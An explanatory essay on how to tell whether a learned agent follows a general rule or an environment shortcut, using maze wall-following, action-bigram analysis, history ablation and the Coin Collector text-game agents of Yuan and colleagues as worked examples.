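# Telling general rules from environment shortcuts in the behaviour of learned agents

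## Rules, shortcuts, memory and the wall-following method

In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on cases not used in training. For an agent, a program that takes a series of actions in an environment, these cases are often new places, such as games, buildings or mazes. An agent that does well in new places may have learned a rule that works widely, or it may rely on something that all the test places happen to share, in which case it will fail in places that lack it. Researchers who want to know which it is often have little more than a record of what the agent saw and did. For instance, in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) looked at which commands followed which in a text-game agent's play and saw that it went round the exits of each room in a fixed order, an old method for getting through mazes.

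### A small maze and a way to walk it

An agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and takes an action. Its policy maps the current observation and any memory to the next action. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a reward for some outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

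Take a maze of seven rooms, with north at the top. The agent starts in A, and the reward is in G.

```
        E
        |
    G — D — F
        |
        B — C
        |
        A
```

The agent sees only which exits its current room has, not the map or the letters. Because it sees only part of the state of its environment, a condition called partial observability, the right choice can depend on the past. Room D, for example, looks the same on every visit, so an agent that relied only on what it currently sees would leave by the same exit every time. If that were the east exit, the agent would walk to F, come back, and walk to F again.

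In the general case, the policy must use every observation so far. According to Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026) in *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, engineers usually handle this with a recurrent neural network, which compresses past observations into a list of numbers and updates that list at every step.

Wall-following needs much less. It means taking exits in a fixed rotational order, counted from the side by which one entered. The right-hand version goes like this:

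1. On entering a room, start from the side you came in by.
2. Go round the room anticlockwise, as seen from above, until you meet an open exit.
3. Leave by it. In a dead end the sweep comes all the way round to the side you came in by, so you turn back.

For a walker, this means turning right if possible, otherwise going straight on, otherwise turning left, and otherwise going back. From A the agent goes north to B, east to C, west to B, north to D, east to F, west to D, north to E, south to D and west to G. This takes nine moves, while the shortest route takes three. If nothing stopped the agent in G, it would continue east to D, south to B and south to A, returning to its starting point after twelve moves in total.

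An agent that has just moved north has come from the south. The previous action therefore provides all the history that wall-following needs, as long as the agent moved and wasn't blocked by a wall. A reactive policy uses only the current observation and, at most, the previous action, so wall-following on a map like this one is reactive.

### Counting pairs of actions

An action bigram is two actions taken at adjacent steps, such as "go north" then "go east". A bigram table gives, for each previous action, the share of times each action follows it. The full tour of the maze contains eleven bigrams in its twelve moves: north, east, west, north, east, west, north, south, west, east, south, south.

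| Previous move | then north | then east | then south | then west | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3 |
| east | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 |
| south | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| west | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The pattern is easier to see when the pairs are described as turns. Six are right turns, four are reversals, one is straight on and none is a left turn. The reversals happen in the four dead ends, C, F, E and G. The agent goes straight on only in B on the way home, where the wall to its right has no exit.

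The table reflects both the agent's policy and the layout of the maze. The same agent in a building of long corridors would produce a table full of "straight on". The lack of left turns doesn't show that the agent avoids them, because left was never the best available exit in this maze. A test for wall-following also needs a record of which exits were open at each step, which makes the prediction precise. Four of the eleven pairs are forced moves out of dead ends, which leaves seven real choices, three in B (three exits) and four in D (four exits). An agent that picked exits at random would match the rule in all seven with probability 1/3³ × 1/4⁴, or about once in 6,900 attempts. That is enough to dismiss chance, but it doesn't rule out another policy that prescribes the same moves.

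### Taking the past away

History ablation means removing, shortening, shuffling or replacing the past information an agent receives to see whether its behaviour changes. It is an intervention, meaning that the analyst changes the environment or the agent rather than just observing. People use the term for two procedures, each suited to a different question.

One procedure changes the trained agent's input but not the agent itself. Suppose the wall-follower always receives "north" as its previous action, whatever it did. It then takes the east exit every time it is in B, and moves back and forth between B and C forever. This shows that the agent's success depended on receiving its actual previous action.

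The other procedure trains a new agent that never had the past information. In the seven-room maze, such an agent can perform perfectly. It learns to go north in rooms with one exit to the north or with three exits, and west in rooms with four, and it reaches G in three moves. This shows that the task, as posed, can be solved without history, but it doesn't show how the first agent worked.

Even the first procedure needs care. A drop in score may mean that the agent used the missing information, or only that the altered input was so unlike anything in training that the network's output became unreliable. If the score does not drop, the same information may survive elsewhere, as it did in a network simulated by Tsybina and colleagues. The network has a short-term memory, modelled on brain cells called astrocytes, that discourages moves into recently visited grid squares, and connection weights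 that change slowly with experience. In an open 10×10 grid, with fresh weights for each trial, it reached the goal in 99.9% of trials with the short-term memory and 45.9% without it. The researchers then ran twenty learning rounds with one fixed start and goal, keeping the short-term memory on during learning and switching it off for each test. Success in those tests rose from 38.6% to 97.4%, and the median route fell from 428 steps to 40. By the end the weights encoded the way to that goal, so switching off the short-term memory had little effect even though the agent was still using past experience.

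External memory is information about the past that is stored in the environment rather than inside the agent, for instance in the agent's position. An agent may be standing against the left wall of a corridor because of a turn it took earlier, and no change to its network removes that information.

### General for which maps?

A general rule is a policy that succeeds across a stated class of environments, including ones not seen in training. An environment shortcut is a policy whose success depends on a feature of the training environments that the class does not guarantee. The retrained agent that goes west in four-exit rooms has learned a shortcut, since its policy works only with G in its current location.

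Both definitions depend on the intended class of maps. The rule "west in four-exit rooms" is fine if the designer wanted an agent for this one maze, but it is a shortcut if the designer wanted an agent for loop-free maps. A loop-free map, called a tree in graph theory, has exactly one route without backtracking between any two places. Wall-following is a general rule if the intended class is loop-free maps, as the next proof shows, but a shortcut if the class is all maps, even though the agent is the same in both cases.

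We also cannot determine the class from training records. A training set of only loop-free mazes belongs to both classes, and the agent succeeds on every maze in it under either description. Someone has to specify what the agent is for, then build test maps that lack the suspect feature.

### Why the method works on loop-free maps

The claim is that on a loop-free map with n rooms, wall-following visits every room and crosses each of the n−1 connections at most twice. (There are n−1 because each room except the starting one has exactly one connection leading back towards the start.)

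Suppose the agent walks from a room u into a neighbouring room v. On a loop-free map, closing the connection between them would cut the map in two. Call the part that contains v the branch. The main step is to show that the agent visits every room of the branch, crosses each connection inside it exactly once in each direction, and then returns to u through the connection it entered by.

The proof is by induction on the size of the branch. If v is the only room in the branch, it is a dead end and the agent turns back. For a larger branch, we assume the claim holds for all smaller ones. Each exit of v other than the entry side leads into a smaller branch, and no two of these branches share a room, because a shared room would create a loop. The agent takes the first exit after its entry side. By assumption, it tours that smaller branch and returns to v by the same exit. It therefore resumes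 its sweep from that exit and takes the next one. It repeats this until it has taken every other exit, then goes back to u through the entry side.

Every exit from the starting room leads into a branch. The agent tours the branches one after another, and when it returns from the last it has visited all n rooms in 2(n−1) moves. For seven rooms, that gives the twelve moves above. If the agent reaches a goal that ends the walk early, it makes fewer moves.

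The proof requires only that each room have a fixed cycle through all its exits. The cycle need not follow rotational order. A three-exit room has only two such cycles, clockwise and anticlockwise, but a four-exit room has six. An agent that cycled through the exits of D in the order east, west, north, south would be just as safe.

Conversely, Czyzowicz, Dobrev and colleagues (2009) prove in *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs* that any agent without memory that can explore every star-shaped map, a central room surrounded by dead ends, must follow the right-hand rule, up to a renumbering of the exits. If a room's exits are numbered from 1 to d, the rule is "enter by exit i, leave by exit (i mod d) + 1". Because the agent's choice of exit depends only on where it entered, its choices must run through all d exits before they repeat, or it will never visit some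 dead end.

If an analyst already knows that an agent uses only the visible exits and its entry side, and that it succeeds on every loop-free map, the theorem implies that the agent follows a fixed cycle at each kind of junction. A bigram table then shows only which cycle it is. If the analyst does not know what information the agent uses, a regular cycle in the table suggests that the agent has no memory, but the theorem does not prove this.

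### A ring with the goal in the middle

Now put eight rooms in a ring around a central goal room X, which opens only onto the middle room of the south side.

```
    1 — 2 — 3
    |       |
    8   X   4
    |   |   |
    7 — 6 — 5
```

The map has nine rooms and nine connections, one more than a loop-free map of that size can have. If the right-hand wall-follower starts in room 2 facing east, it walks clockwise through 3, 4 and 5, and enters room 6 heading west. The exit to X is now on its right, so it goes in and reaches the goal in five moves.

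If the agent faces west at the start, it walks anticlockwise through rooms 1, 8 and 7 and enters room 6 heading east. The outer wall is on its right and the way ahead is open, so it continues to room 5. It would try the exit to X next if it came back into room 6 from room 5, as the proof shows it must on a loop-free map. On this map, it enters from room 7 again. After eight moves it is back in room 2 facing west, and it repeats the circuit forever.

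The agent uses the same policy in both walks, and each pair of moves fits "right, then straight on, then left", so a record of the failed walk supports the wall-following diagnosis just as well as a record of the successful one. Whether the agent finds X on this map depends on its initial heading. Closing any one of the eight connections in the ring removes the loop, and the agent then finds X from either heading.

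The anticlockwise walker has its right hand on the outer wall, and the clockwise walker has its right hand on the walls around X, which do not touch the outer wall. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) gives the general warning that a wall-follower can loop endlessly in a space with disjoint obstacles.

How often loops defeat a wall-follower depends partly on how many there are. Tsybina and colleagues ran a left-hand wall-follower on 1,000 tasks at each of several wall densities in a 10×10 grid, with a limit of 1,000 steps. It reached the goal in 8.7% of tasks with no inner walls, 17.7% with a fifth of the possible walls in place, 63.4% with two fifths and 96.5% with three fifths. The open grid has 180 connections between its 100 cells, 81 more than a loop-free map connecting them all would have. At two fifths, at least nine surplus connections remain. At three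 fifths, only 72 connections are left, too few to connect all the cells, and the agent walks in a small fragment with few loops or none. A researcher who had tested only at that density could easily have mistaken wall-following for a general way to solve mazes.

### What the classical methods have to remember

Sources describe the same wall-following method but disagree about how much memory it takes. Czyzowicz and colleagues count zero bits, because their agent receives its entry side as an input. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (Bojko, Gotfryd and colleagues, 2021) reports the same for trees, and adds that a deterministic agent with no memory cannot explore them without the entry side, because it needs at least d different inputs to be able to choose any of d exits. Tsybina and colleagues count two stored variables, the heading and a flag for whether the agent is following a wall.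 The designer of a learned agent faces the same choice between input and memory, and can supply the previous action at each step or leave the network to retain it.

An agent needs extra memory to know when to stop exploring. Bojko and colleagues note that an agent that must explore a tree of n rooms and then halt where it started needs memory that grows with the logarithm of n, if no memory is available outside the agent. A wall-follower without that memory keeps touring the rooms, which does no harm if the run ends when it reaches the goal.

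The Pledge algorithm adds a running total of the agent's turning to the wall-following method. Abelson and diSessa, in *Turtle Geometry* (1980), credit it to John Pledge of Exeter, who devised it at age 12. The agent picks a preferred direction, say north, and walks that way until it hits an obstacle. It then turns left and follows the obstacle, keeping it on the right, while adding up all its turning, with left turns positive and right turns negative. It leaves the obstacle only when the total is exactly zero.

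A simpler version, in which the agent leaves the wall whenever it faces north again, can trap it in a loop. The agent needs the count because it faces the same way after a full turn as after no turn at all. Abelson and diSessa prove that the count is enough to get the agent out of any finite maze that has a way out. If the agent repeated a path that included free walking, its turning along that path would sum to zero. They show that this is impossible, because such a path could be deformed into a simple closed curve, whose turning must be 360° in one direction or the other. The agent could otherwise get stuck only by circling a single closed wall. If it is outside that wall, each circuit lowers the count until it reaches zero and the agent leaves, so it can circle forever only if it is inside the wall, where there is no way out.

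That guarantee applies to leaving a maze, but *Rapid Vector-based Any-angle Path Planning with Non-convex Obstacles* (2024) points out that the algorithm cannot reach a chosen point within one. The ring is an example. Starting in room 2 with north preferred, the agent meets the outer wall at once, turns left and walks anticlockwise. Each circuit adds 360° to its count, so it follows the wall forever, passing the opening to X every time.

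In Trémaux's algorithm, which Lucas described for general readers in *The game of labyrinths* (1882), the walker marks a passage each time it goes through. It prefers unmarked passages, never takes one with two marks, and turns back when a new passage leads to a junction it has already visited. *The labyrinth problem* (Tarry, 1895) treats the algorithm as a special case of a broader rule. In the ring, a Trémaux walker that sets off anticlockwise and passes X's opening comes round to room 2 after eight moves, recognises it, turns back, and reaches room 6 from the other side. The only unmarked exit from room 6 leads to X, which the walker enters on move 13.

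The next table gives Tsybina and colleagues' counts for an open 10×10 grid, excluding the current position, and the share of single-goal tasks each method completed.

| Method | What it keeps between moves | Variables | Goals reached, no inner walls | Goals reached, 60% of walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following | heading, wall-following flag | 2 | 8.7% | 96.5% |
| Pledge | heading, preferred heading, wall-following flag, turn count | 4 | 38.4% | 60.5% |
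| Trémaux | passage marks, visited flags, arrival direction, re-entry flag | 282 | 100% | 100% |

The wall-follower and Pledge each store the same number of variables as the grid grows, though the value of Pledge's turn count may increase. Trémaux stores one variable per connection, one per cell and two more, so a 100×100 grid would need 29,802. More memory does not always lead to more success. Pledge stores twice as much as the wall-follower but does far worse in dense mazes, because it uses the extra memory to escape and the goal in these tasks is inside the maze.

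Trémaux's record is larger than necessary. Czyzowicz and colleagues recount that no agent with a fixed amount of memory can explore every map, and that memory growing with the logarithm of the number of rooms is both required and sufficient. These results assume that rooms carry no labels and that an adversary may number the exits in a misleading order. If each room instead carries two well-chosen bits of information, an agent with fixed memory can explore any map.

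## Coin Collector: an agent that always took exits in the same order

In 2018, Yuan and colleagues examined the commands of an agent that played Coin Collector, a family of text games they had designed to study exploration. Each game is a chain of rooms, with the player starting at one end and a coin at the other. The player reads a description of its current room after each command and wins by taking the coin.

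The games come in three modes. In easy mode, the chain has no side rooms. In medium mode, each room on the path connects to one dead-end side room, and in hard mode it connects to two. A room in the middle of a hard chain has exits on all four sides, with one leading back, one leading on, and two leading to dead ends. No map contains a loop. The level is the length of the shortest solution, so a level-30 game takes at least 30 commands.

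In easy mode, the player only has to avoid undoing its last move. In the other two modes, a player that comes back from a dead end also has to choose an exit it hasn't tried. Yuan and colleagues saw two ways to do this. The player can remember which exits of each room it has used, or it can follow the wall, which works on any loop-free map and takes less memory.

TextWorld generates the maps and writes the descriptions. One easy game opens in a cookhouse with "an unguarded exit to the south", which leads to a study where the text suggests trying west or north. Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues (2020) report in *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* that a description averages about 64 tokens (roughly, words), so an agent has to learn to pick out the exits from a lot of other text. A given room always has the same description, as Yuan and colleagues note in a second version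 of their paper from October 2018, so an agent that plays the same game many times can learn to recognise its rooms.

### What the networks receive

Yuan and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The first, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates each command's Q-value, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it issues that command now. It usually issues the command with the highest estimate. A command consists of a verb ("go" or "take") and an object (one of the four directions or "coin"). There are ten possible combinations, and the game accepts five of them.

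The DQN processes the description word by word with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and averages the outputs into one list of numbers. Two small networks turn this list into a score for each verb and a score for each object, and the Q-value of a command is the average of its two scores. The LSTM's memory carries information only from one word to the next within a text, and nothing in the DQN carries over from one game step to the next.

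That would leave the agent unable to tell where it had come from, so Yuan and colleagues added the previous command to the text. This gives the DQN exactly the inputs of a reactive policy.

The second agent, DRQN, has another LSTM in the part that scores commands. This one does carry its state from step to step, so the agent can in principle remember the whole game.

### A reward for seeing new rooms

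The game gives a reward only for taking the coin, which an agent issuing random commands will rarely do in a long game. Yuan and colleagues therefore added one of two bonuses for visiting rooms.

The cumulative bonus is β·n^(−1/3), where n is the number of times the agent has seen the current description since training began and β is 1. The agent receives a bonus of 1 the first time it sees a description, 0.5 the eighth time and 0.1 the thousandth time. Agents trained with this bonus have a plus sign in their names, as in DQN+.

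The episodic bonus gives the agent a reward of β only the first time it sees a description in each attempt at a game. The count resets to zero at the start of each attempt, so the bonus never fades. A double plus marks agents with this bonus, as in DQN++.

Without a bonus, neither agent learned even simple games. The cumulative bonus helped somewhat, but less as the games became harder, while the episodic bonus remained very helpful.

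The episodic bonus is the same for a dead end as for the next room on the path. It also outweighs the coin for most of the game, because agents with a bonus used a discount factor of 0.5, which halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. At the start of a level-10 game, the coin is at least ten commands away, so its reward counts for at most 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, of its full value. The agent therefore learned mostly from how soon it would see another new room. Touring the rooms by taking exits in a fixed order does well by that measure, though not as well as knowing the route.

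### Results on unseen games

For each mode, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on sets of 1 to 500 level-10 games and tested them on 10 unseen games at each of levels 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30. No test game shared its descriptions or its shortest route with a training game. During testing, the networks stayed fixed, the bonus was off, and the agent always chose the verb and object with the highest scores.

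In easy mode, both DQN++ and DRQN++ solved almost all unseen level-30 games after training on 500 games. With fewer training games, the recurrent agent, DRQN++, generalised better.

In hard mode, however, the agents' reward on unseen games began to fall after a certain amount of training, while their reward on the training games kept rising. Yuan and colleagues therefore made a validation set of ten more level-10 hard games and reported test results from the point in training where the agent did best on that set. The near-perfect agent comes from that point, and it may not have stayed that good with further training. The reward may explain the decline, because an agent that has memorised a training game enters a new room with every move, while a wall-follower spends about a third of its moves walking back out of dead ends.

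They also tried giving the agents the observations from the previous four steps, a variant they marked with an H.

| Agent | Information about the past | Unseen hard games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN++ | previous command | near perfect |
| DQN++H | previous command, last four observations | weaker |
| DRQN++ | previous command, recurrent memory | weaker |
| DRQN++H | previous command, last four observations, recurrent memory | better than the two weaker agents |

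All the agents could memorise the 500 training games. The agent with the least information about the past did best on new games. Of the two agents with four extra observations, only the recurrent one generalised well.

This comparison is a history ablation with a new agent trained for each set of inputs. DQN++'s success shows that an agent can solve unseen hard games with no history beyond the previous command. DQN++H and DRQN++ also received the previous command and could have learned to rely on it, so their weaker results don't show that extra history is harmful in itself. They learned something else, perhaps because a longer history makes it easier to recognise a particular training game.

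The test sets are so small that an agent failing a quarter of all level-30 hard games would still solve ten out of ten about one time in eighteen. Yuan and colleagues needed to know how the agent was solving the games before they could say anything about hard games in general.

### The pairs of commands

The researchers looked at every pair of consecutive commands that DQN++ gave. Except when moving back out of dead ends, the agent always explored exits in anticlockwise order. They concluded that it had learned a general strategy that needs no history beyond the previous command and works in every possible hard game because the maps have no loops.

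The paper gives the finding only in words, but a bigram table of the agent's moves follows from it. After a move north, the next exit anticlockwise from the entry side is east. By the same rule, east leads to south, south to west, and west to north. In a dead end, the agent reverses its last move.

The shares in the next table assume that the onward exit is equally likely to be on any of the three sides other than the entry side. Under this assumption, the agent visits one dead end per room on the path on average, so two of every three moves end in a room on the path and one ends in a dead end.

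| Previous command | then north | then east | then south | then west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go north | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| go east | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| go south | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| go west | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 16 possible pairs of consecutive moves occur, of which four are right turns and four are reversals. The four left turns and the four ways of going straight on do not occur.

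The lack of left turns is stronger evidence for the rule here than it was in the seven-room maze. Every room in the middle of a hard chain has all four exits open, so the agent could have turned left or gone straight on in any of them. A single left turn would have contradicted the rule. A level-30 game contains nearly 60 such choices on average, and there is a negligible probability that random choices would all agree with the rule.

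The table assumes that "anti-clockwise" describes the order in which the agent takes a room's exits. An agent that follows this order turns right each time, so its compass headings run clockwise: north, east, south, west. If Yuan and colleagues meant that the headings ran anticlockwise, the table's right turns should be left turns. Their wording refers to exits, which favours the table as given.

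### Why one command of history is enough

The hardest case for such an agent is returning from a dead end to a room it has already seen. Its input no longer includes the command that first brought it there. For example, the agent might enter a room from the south, with dead ends to the east and north and the next room on the path to the west.

| Previous command | Exits in the description | Next command | Result |
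|---|---|---|---|
| go north | all four | go east | dead end |
| go east | west | go west | back in the room |
| go west | all four | go north | dead end |
| go north | south | go south | back in the room |
| go south | all four | go west | next room on the path |

When the agent comes back from the east, its previous command is "go west", just as it would be if it were entering the room for the first time from that side. The previous command doesn't distinguish these cases, but going north is right in both. The command identifies the exit the agent has just used, and as long as the agent has kept to the order, it has already tried every exit between its original entry side and that one.

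The entry side comes last in the order, and one of the other three exits always leads further along the path, so the agent finds the next room before it would go back. This is why it reverses only in dead ends. "Go north" appears twice in the first column of the table, followed by different commands, but the agent can tell which one to issue from the number of exits in the description.

The design of DQN++ makes some of this regularity expected. The network's only information about the past is the previous command, so the claim that the agent needs no more history than that follows from the design, not from the bigrams. If the agent also ignores room names and can solve every hard game, it must follow one of the six fixed cycles through a four-exit room, by the same reasoning as in Czyzowicz and colleagues' theorem, and the bigrams show only which cycle it follows.

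Only two of the six orders are rotational, meaning they go round the room in one direction. If all six were equally likely to result from training, a rotational order would appear a third of the time.

The bigrams add information that the test scores cannot provide. We can infer little about the fifty-first map from fifty successes, but if the agent follows a fixed cycle in every room, the proof for loop-free maps applies to hard games of any length, and the agent can fail only by running out of steps.

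### The cost in moves

In each room on the path, the correct exit is the first, second or third that the agent tries. Each dead end it enters before that adds two moves, one in and one out, so leaving the room takes 1 move if the path turns right, 3 if it goes straight on and 5 if it turns left. The average is 3 whenever the path turns left as often as it turns right. Thirty rooms would then take about 90 moves on average and 150 at most.

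The documentation for TextWorld's *Coin Collector* describes a chain with a set number of rooms, with the player at one end and the coin at the other. Madotto and colleagues report at most 90 rooms in their level-30 hard games, which fits a path of 30 rooms with two dead ends attached to each. If so, the shortest solution is 29 moves followed by "take coin".

The first room then has only three exits, since no room comes before it. The agent starts with no previous command, so its first choice follows no order. If it continues anticlockwise from whichever exit it chose, it again needs 1, 3 or 5 moves to leave. After returning from a dead end, though, it may have to skip the side with no exit and go straight across the room. An agent that follows the rule can therefore still produce a straight-on pair, but at most once per game.

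With L rooms on the path, the agent issues 3(L−1)+1 commands on average and 5(L−1)+1 at most. An agent that chooses among the open exits at random and takes the coin when it sees it issues (L−1)(3L−1)+1 on average, which the last column of the next table gives for comparison.

| Level | Shortest solution | Anticlockwise order, average | Anticlockwise order, maximum | Random exits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
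| 5 | 5 | 13 | 21 | 57 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 46 | 262 |
| 15 | 15 | 43 | 71 | 617 |
| 20 | 20 | 58 | 96 | 1,122 |
| 30 | 30 | 88 | 146 | 2,582 |

Yuan and colleagues stopped each test game after 200 steps. An agent that keeps to the anticlockwise order finishes within that limit on every map at every level tested. During training on hard games the limit was 100 steps, which is also more than such an agent ever needs at level 10. An agent that wanders at random will usually find the coin in time at level 5 but hardly ever at level 30, so success at level 5 is weak evidence of any strategy.

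*Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (Kimura, Ono and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements from a different agent that fit this calculation. The agent's input includes which directions it has already visited and which one it first came from. The rule they read off its network is to take an exit it hasn't visited and didn't first come from, and to go back once it has visited them all. On unseen games of levels 5 to 25, averaging 15, the agent took 15.0 steps in easy mode, 28.6 in medium mode and 42.0 in hard mode. The calculation above gives 15, 29 and 43, if the five levels are equally common and a room in medium mode takes 1 or 3 moves.

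The match supports the assumptions about the maps, but it also means that we cannot tell from the number of steps which rule an agent follows, because any agent that tries each exit once and never goes back along the path will have about the same average. Kimura and colleagues' rule does not specify the order of the untried exits, so an agent that follows it could turn left or go straight on where the anticlockwise agent never would, and a bigram table can show that difference.

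The number of steps does distinguish an exit order from a memorised route. Madotto and colleagues ran the original code on ten hard level-30 games with a limit of 50 steps, training and testing on the same game each time. DQN++ took 38.8 steps on average and DRQN++ took 42.0, compared with 88 for the anticlockwise order. An agent that finishes in 38.8 steps enters only four or five dead ends, so it must have learned most of the route. A wall-follower would almost never have finished within the limit. The same network and bonus can thus lead to a very different policy when the agent trains on a single game under a tighter limit.

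With a worst case of 146 steps, DQN++ should have solved every test game if it always followed the order, returned from every dead end and took the coin when it saw it. Yuan and colleagues describe its performance as *near* perfect, so it must have failed at least occasionally. One possible cause is a wasted command. If the agent tries to take a coin in a room without one, it stays where it is, and its previous command becomes "take coin". The network then has no record of the side it came in by. Because it always picks its highest-scoring words and the description hasn't changed, it may go on issuing the same command until time runs out. Yuan and colleagues do not describe the failures, so this is a guess.

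### Attempts to reproduce the result

In *Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Generalisation in Interactive Text-based Environments*, Toledo, Buys and Shock (2023) returned to Coin Collector with the original code to compare DQN with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the probability of each command directly instead of estimating its value. They left out hard mode because they could not reproduce the reported results with that code.

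Toledo and colleagues do not say how far their attempts fell short, and the attempts could have failed in several ways even if the original result was right. Yuan and colleagues had to pick the right moment in training, and another run might reach a general policy only briefly or not at all. Still, the bigram finding concerns an agent trained in hard mode, and the failure of researchers who had the code is a reason to doubt that training reliably produces such an agent.

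In the other two modes, Toledo and colleagues trained agents on 1, 10, 100 or 500 level-10 games and tested them on the same five levels as before. Neither method did adequately with 1 or 10 training games. In easy mode, REINFORCE matched or beat DQN at every level, and its peak with 100 games was about the same as DQN's with 500. REINFORCE was also more stable, while DQN generalised less well as training went on, much as Yuan and colleagues had seen in hard mode.

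In medium mode, DQN did better overall at first, largely because REINFORCE learned nothing when trained on 500 games. Toledo and colleagues then raised the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives later rewards more weight. With that change, REINFORCE trained on 500 games did significantly better than DQN on all the medium test sets. How well an agent generalises in this game therefore depends heavily on the discount factor, which is unrelated to how much history the agent receives.

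Two other papers report very low scores for similar agents on unseen hard games, but neither repeats the original experiment. The agent that Yuan and colleagues analysed had trained on 500 games. Kimura and colleagues' version of DQN++ trained on only 50, all at level 5, and earned an average reward of 0.04. In *Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Text-Based Policy Learning* (Chaudhury, Sen and colleagues, 2021), ordinary DQN and DRQN agents trained on 25 or 50 games and solved at most 2% of the unseen hard games.

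Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the bigram analysis. Madotto et al. and Toledo et al. report rewards, scores or numbers of steps. Chaudhury et al. look for the rule behind their own agent's behaviour, but they read it from the network's weights, as Kimura et al. do. Their rule is to take an exit the agent has not yet visited, and the agent gets the list of visited exits from a separate table.

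Neither 2018 version of Yuan and colleagues' paper gives any bigram counts or the number of pairs they examined. A table of counts would show whether the agent went clockwise or anticlockwise, and whether "always" covers every pair in every test game, including the games it lost. The evidence for the anticlockwise order is one sentence describing a single kind of agent.

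## Other mechanisms that would produce the same commands

Suppose DQN++ did take exits in anticlockwise order in every game it played. Yuan and colleagues inferred that it had learned a general strategy that needs no history beyond the previous command. The order of exits can't establish that by itself, because at least four mechanisms could produce it:

- The agent follows a reactive rule and takes the next open exit anticlockwise from the side it came in by.
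- The agent searches with a memory. It keeps a record of the exits it has tried in each room, takes an untried one, and goes back the way it first came when none are left. If several are untried, it takes the first one anticlockwise from the side by which it first entered. Computer scientists call this depth-first search.
- The agent has memorised a route, with one exit for each room description.
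- The agent takes exits in the order in which the text mentions them, and the text happens to mention them anticlockwise.

### Two agents that issue the same commands

Take a loop-free map of five rooms. The agent starts in A, and the coin is in E.

```
    E
    |
    B — C
    |   |
    A   D
```

| Room | Open exits | Previous command | Exits tried here before | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
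| A | north | none | none | go north |
| B | north, east, south | go north | none | go east |
| C | south, west | go east | none | go south |
| D | north | go south | none | go north |
| C | south, west | go north | south | go west |
| B | north, east, south | go west | east | go north |

The reactive agent and the agent with a memory issue the same six commands, but they choose them using different information. The reactive agent uses the open exits and the previous command, while the agent with a memory uses the open exits, the exits it has tried, and the side it first entered from.

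The same thing happens on every loop-free map. An agent always returns from a branch by the exit it left through, as in the proof for wall-following, so the next untried exit is also the next one anticlockwise. When no untried exits are left, both agents go back the way they first came.

The two agents behave differently only after a complete tour of the map, when the one with a memory can tell that it has finished. A Coin Collector game ends before then, so their transcripts are identical, and counting command sequences of any length cannot distinguish them.

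The agents store very different amounts of information. A search with a memory is a version of Tarry's algorithm. As Tsybina and colleagues describe it, the algorithm never takes a connection twice in the same direction, and it leaves a room by the connection it first entered through only when no other is available. It has to store a flag for each direction of each connection and a first-entry direction for each room. On the five-room map, this means eight flags and four directions, while the reactive agent stores only its previous command.

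Roboticists treat the two methods as nearly interchangeable. *Design for One, Deploy for Many* (Argote-Gerald, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that guides groups of robots through tree-shaped mazes by taking the leftmost unexplored passage and turning back at dead ends. The paper describes this search as effectively wall-following. One robot leads, and when another robot is in its way, that robot takes over the lead. The successive leaders trace the path of a single wall-follower, though no one robot has to walk all of it.

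### What rules out the alternatives for DQN++

The design of DQN++, not its bigrams, rules out a record of the exits it has tried, because the only past information it receives is its previous command. The game doesn't keep a record for the agent either, because a room's text never changes.

This argument has a small gap. The network receives its previous command as input, so that command could carry information forward. Five of the ten possible commands do nothing in the game, and one of these could serve as a marker. For example, "take east" could mean that the east exit leads to a dead end. The bigrams do help here, because a record containing only moves in the same rotational order has no such markers.

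The unseen games are evidence against memorised routes. Their descriptions were new, so the agent had no memorised exit for any of their rooms. It might still have responded to familiar words, such as room names, and picked one fixed exit for each new description. But after returning from a dead end, it would read the same description and go straight back in. It could therefore reach the coin only by picking the right exit in every room on the path, out of three in the first room and four in each later one. The chance of that is 1 in 192 at level 5 and less than 1 in 10¹⁷ at level 30.

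It would be hard to rule out memorisation without testing agents on unseen games. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained agents on 12 text adventures. For one agent, they replaced each observation and command with a fixed list of random numbers, which identified the text but carried none of its meaning. This agent did at least as well as one that read the words in every game except *Zork I*, and averaged 25% of the maximum score, against 21% for the agent that read the words. Each agent trained and played in the same game and chose from a list of valid commands, so it could do well by memorising the value of each command in each situation.

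Results from unseen games only show how the agent plays in unseen games, though. DQN++ could memorise its training games, so it may have followed learned routes in familiar rooms and the anticlockwise order everywhere else. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether their bigrams came from training games, test games or both. If the agent used learned routes in training games, a bigram table for those games would contain left turns and straight-on moves.

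Neither the design nor the unseen games exclude a rule based on wording. DQN++ reads each description word by word, so it can respond to word order. It might find the exit it came in by and take the next one in the text, returning to the first exit after the last. This rule gives each room a fixed cycle of exits, so it would solve any loop-free map as long as the text stayed the same between visits. It would look anticlockwise only if TextWorld listed exits in anticlockwise order in every room. Yuan and colleagues print a short sample of play, but its rooms have only one or two exits, so it can't show whether TextWorld does this. Anyone with the game files could check without running an agent.

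### The agents that did have a memory

The argument from design does not apply to the other agents trained on hard games. In a hard-mode room, the agent makes its last choice four moves after first entering, when it has visited two dead ends. A search with a memory therefore has to look back only four steps.

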